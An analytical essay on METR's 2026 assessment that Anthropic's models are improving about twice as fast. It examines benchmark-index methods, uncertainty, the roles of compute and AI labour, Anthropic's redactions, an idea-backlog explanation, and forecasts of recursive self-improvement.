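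According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

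Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low figure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration due to AI.

### Reading a slope from benchmark scores

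Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. In an index of this kind, each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and the model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

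METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted a line to its models that rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then landed 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. One model above the line can't show whether progress has become faster or has jumped once, but METR also had access to unreleased models, which it dated from the day most employees could use them. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and made a single jump a less plausible explanation.

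The 95% interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters so much now because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and near the top of a benchmark a few questions can change a model's estimated ability a lot. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, the formula raises a model's ability by 0.04 points when its benchmark score goes from 50% to 51%, but by 0.42 points when it goes from 97% to 98%.

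The estimate also depends on the earlier growth rate. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later growth look faster. If the company's underlying rate had been 18 points a year instead of 13.6, the recent growth would be only 1.4 times that rate. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

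### Compute, hiring and the case for AI as the cause

More training compute could have made the line steeper without any help from AI. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that compute did not grow faster than before. If so, the acceleration must have come from better methods.

It is still unclear where the better methods came from. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

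Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview support METR's view of the earlier period. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped them significantly. If that is right, human ideas moved the index by several months as recently as early 2026.

Computing power also enters in another way. The compute for experiments is separate from the compute for training the final model, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% leaves it out. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, in which progress in methods is proportional to

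$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}.$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The right way to divide the credit depends on the purpose. AI may have given the company a reason to buy the chips, but a government that limited compute for experiments would still slow progress.

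A sharper objection is that the acceleration has little to do with AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, responds to METR's assessment by comparing the laboratories' histories. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. The rate of improvement in the industry's best score has therefore not doubled twice. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration isn't just the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than at OpenAI.

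The public record fits nostalgebraist's account reasonably well. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024 and connects it with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and gave the same explanation. But Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, well before its own acceleration, so the account holds only if the training that mattered most came later. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and could presumably judge this, but outsiders can't read its reasons for crediting AI.

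### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR says that what it saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

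The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted, matters most here. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of new ideas would be such a bottleneck, but without the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for that shortage or only for shortages of chips, staff and data.

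The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters more for conceptual research than for most other questions. A benchmark needs an answer key or a scoring program, so a model that became much better at choosing research questions might gain very little on AECI. A model could also gain a lot on AECI without getting any better at choosing them. METR regards the link between its index and broader ability as uncertain. The doubling is therefore evidence about how fast Anthropic makes models better at checkable work, but it doesn't show whether their ability to supply concepts is improving at the same rate.

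METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, covers an earlier set of models. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. Readers of the public version would therefore have been more confident than Anthropic was that the company had not reached a factor of two.

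This was better evidence than Anthropic had offered in the spring. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the argument for that conclusion inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, in which it counted missing answers as negative ones, and had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

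Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its share-sale documents, the company said it might "imminently" reach that point. Cotra (2026) thinks it already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

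### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI did cause the doubling, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works this out in three steps.

The first step concerns better methods. Let $m$ be the share of past growth in effective compute that came from them. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps to its old rate, growth from methods has to rise by a factor of

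$$\frac{1 + m}{m} = 1 + \frac{1}{m}.$$

If methods supplied half of past growth, the factor is 3. At the 59% share implied by Epoch AI's best guess, it is 2.7. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Under that assumption, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as effective to produce the required progress.

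Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks it may need to be around tenfold after several months. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day, which is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

Cotra points out that this is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the programmers in its 2025 trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

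The answer is also sensitive to the exponent on labour. The table shows how much more effective labour must be for methods to improve three times as fast.

| Assumption about labour and experiment compute | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.55 on labour, compute unaffected | 7.4 times |
| Exponent of 0.5 on labour, compute unaffected | 9 times |
| Exponent of 0.35 on labour, compute unaffected | 23 times |
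| Labour and compute grow by the same factor, exponents sum to 1 | 3 times |

An exponent of 0.35, the top of the range in Thomas Kwa's forecasting model, implies more help from AI than even the employees claim. Either labour counts for more than Kwa assumed, or something else caused part of the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection matters because, as the last row shows, a threefold gain from AI would be enough to explain the acceleration if experiment compute grew along with labour.

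The volume of code gives a rough independent check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research, and most of the available measurements concern engineering. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued in July that if the code were as good and as concise as before, coding agents would have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed.

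We can apply the fixed-shares formula in reverse to numbers from a real laboratory. If employees are 12 times faster and methods improve 2.7 times as fast, the formula implies that 69% of the research process has sped up and 31% has not. The employees were asked about their work as a whole. If their answers took all of it into account, including the thinking, then most of the 31% should be time spent waiting for experiments. If they were mainly thinking of code, it could just as well be time spent waiting for ideas.

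### What a doubling implies about ideas

If progress depended on a slow supply of ideas from people, and models added none, faster coding could not double a laboratory's pace for long. The doubling has three possible explanations: ideas were not scarce, models now supply them, or the laboratory is using up ideas it already had.

The best public evidence that ideas were not scarce comes from the researcher who used to skip experiments. People at Anthropic had ideas they thought worth testing but lacked the time to write the code. If they had plenty of such ideas and kept having more, then engineering and chips were limiting progress, which should continue to speed up as agents get better and the company buys hardware.

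But the same testimony fits a laboratory working through a backlog. Suppose its researchers have 60 testable ideas a year and used to test 50 of them, leaving 100 untested after ten years. If agents then let the laboratory test 100 a year, progress doubles, but the backlog shrinks by 40 a year and runs out in two and a half years. After that, the laboratory can test only the 60 new ideas its researchers have each year, so progress falls to 1.2 times the old rate. In practice the slowdown would start earlier, because researchers will have tested their most promising ideas first.

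Nostalgebraist gives a version of the same explanation, but with one large idea, reinforcement learning for reasoning, instead of many small ones. The idea already existed, and on this account Anthropic took longer to get its full benefit. At OpenAI, growth continued steadily at the higher rate after the break.

The evidence that models supply the ideas themselves is weaker. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This means that models had not taken over the conceptual work at the laboratories as of October, but people and models could be developing ideas together, as OpenAI's staff say they do with Codex in their pretraining research.

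Later data could tell the explanations apart.

| If the doubling happened because | Pace of progress | Gain per experiment | Where the largest gains come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideas were not scarce** | Rises with chips and better agents | Roughly steady | Mostly people, who keep having enough ideas |
| **Models supply ideas** | Rises even if people propose no more than before | Steady or rising | Proposals that dated logs trace to models |
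| **The laboratory is using up old ideas** | Levels off or falls back | Falls | Ideas that people had before the acceleration |

The public evidence so far seems to fit a backlog of untested ideas slightly better than the alternatives, because people METR interviewed described faster testing and Anthropic credited people with the Mythos Preview gains. This evidence can't show how large the backlog is, and if it is very large, ideas would seem plentiful for years.

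A return to the old rate should be visible from the pace alone by late 2027, if the benchmarks are still hard enough to register it. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would add about 26 points to AECI in a year, compared with about 14 at the old rate. That 12-point difference is twice the lead that Mythos Preview had over its trend. It is also larger than the uncertainty interval on Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro on the public index, which is about seven points wide. Telling the other two explanations apart would require access to the laboratory's records of who proposed what.

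### Forecasts that extend the acceleration

Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simpler calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a laboratory already works at twice its old pace, and its pace doubles again each time it completes what would once have been two years of progress. The first doubling takes one year, the next six months and the one after that three months, so all the doublings together fit within two years. But if each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a year.

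How quickly ideas get harder to find determines which of these is closer to the truth, and also whether self-improvement compounds at all. Cotra includes that effect in her estimate of how much AI helps today. She calls the estimate very uncertain and her model of labour and compute very simple, and says that a gain substantially above or below tenfold is plausible. Her conclusion also starts from a doubling, and she has not seen the main evidence for it.

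Other forecasters drew similar conclusions. Mowshowitz places the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on the share of its research that Claude leads. If the trend holds, Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year, though people could still be choosing the questions.

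The result surprised some close observers, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, his forecast was too low, which is some reason to distrust the models that made a large acceleration look unlikely.

Naam objects that forecasts like these rest on benchmarks and that models do much less well on real work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implies that the best model on September 1 could complete tasks that take 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the corresponding ratios are 111 and 114. Between June and October, the task length that OpenAI's agents could handle at this reliability also grew much more slowly than either forecast predicts.

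Naam's article lists three replies from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating task lengths, which would weaken the comparison without showing that the agents are better. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Part of the gap seems to come from comparing different models, because the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the estimates to the same models. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so nobody can check how much of the remaining gap its lead would explain.

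The last reply is that some of the delegated tasks are impossible, which could matter a lot at a threshold of 80%. If 15% of tasks can't be done because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%, even on the shortest tasks. Impossible tasks matter less at a lower threshold, and agents at OpenAI already complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

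Naam's data also address a different question from METR's, because a laboratory can double its pace with unreliable agents if their failures do little harm and people notice them. The data are stronger evidence against forecasts in which agents soon work without people, where nobody would catch the failures.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, partly on the grounds that no runaway acceleration was visible. He wrote this in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and allowed that he could be wrong because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. A doubling at one company is still not a runaway, especially if the figure for all developers is nearer 1.4, but the lack of visible acceleration is now weaker evidence for his view.

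OpenAI's plans go further than anything METR measured. The company aims to follow its research intern with an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A researcher in the full sense would have to decide which questions to ask, so to meet the target, models would have to develop research taste within about sixteen months.

In an essay of November 22, 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI could not only speed up engineering but also help pretraining research produce a series of basic breakthroughs as early as 2027. His forecast bears on the supply of ideas more directly than Cotra's, because it could fail even if benchmark scores kept rising at their present rate. If large advances kept arriving about once every seven years, the chance of two or more in a single year would be about 1%, so a series of them in 2027 would be strong evidence that the supply of ideas had changed. The forecast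 would be easier to check if people outside OpenAI agreed beforehand on what counts as a basic breakthrough, and if the company kept dated records of whether a model or a person proposed each one.
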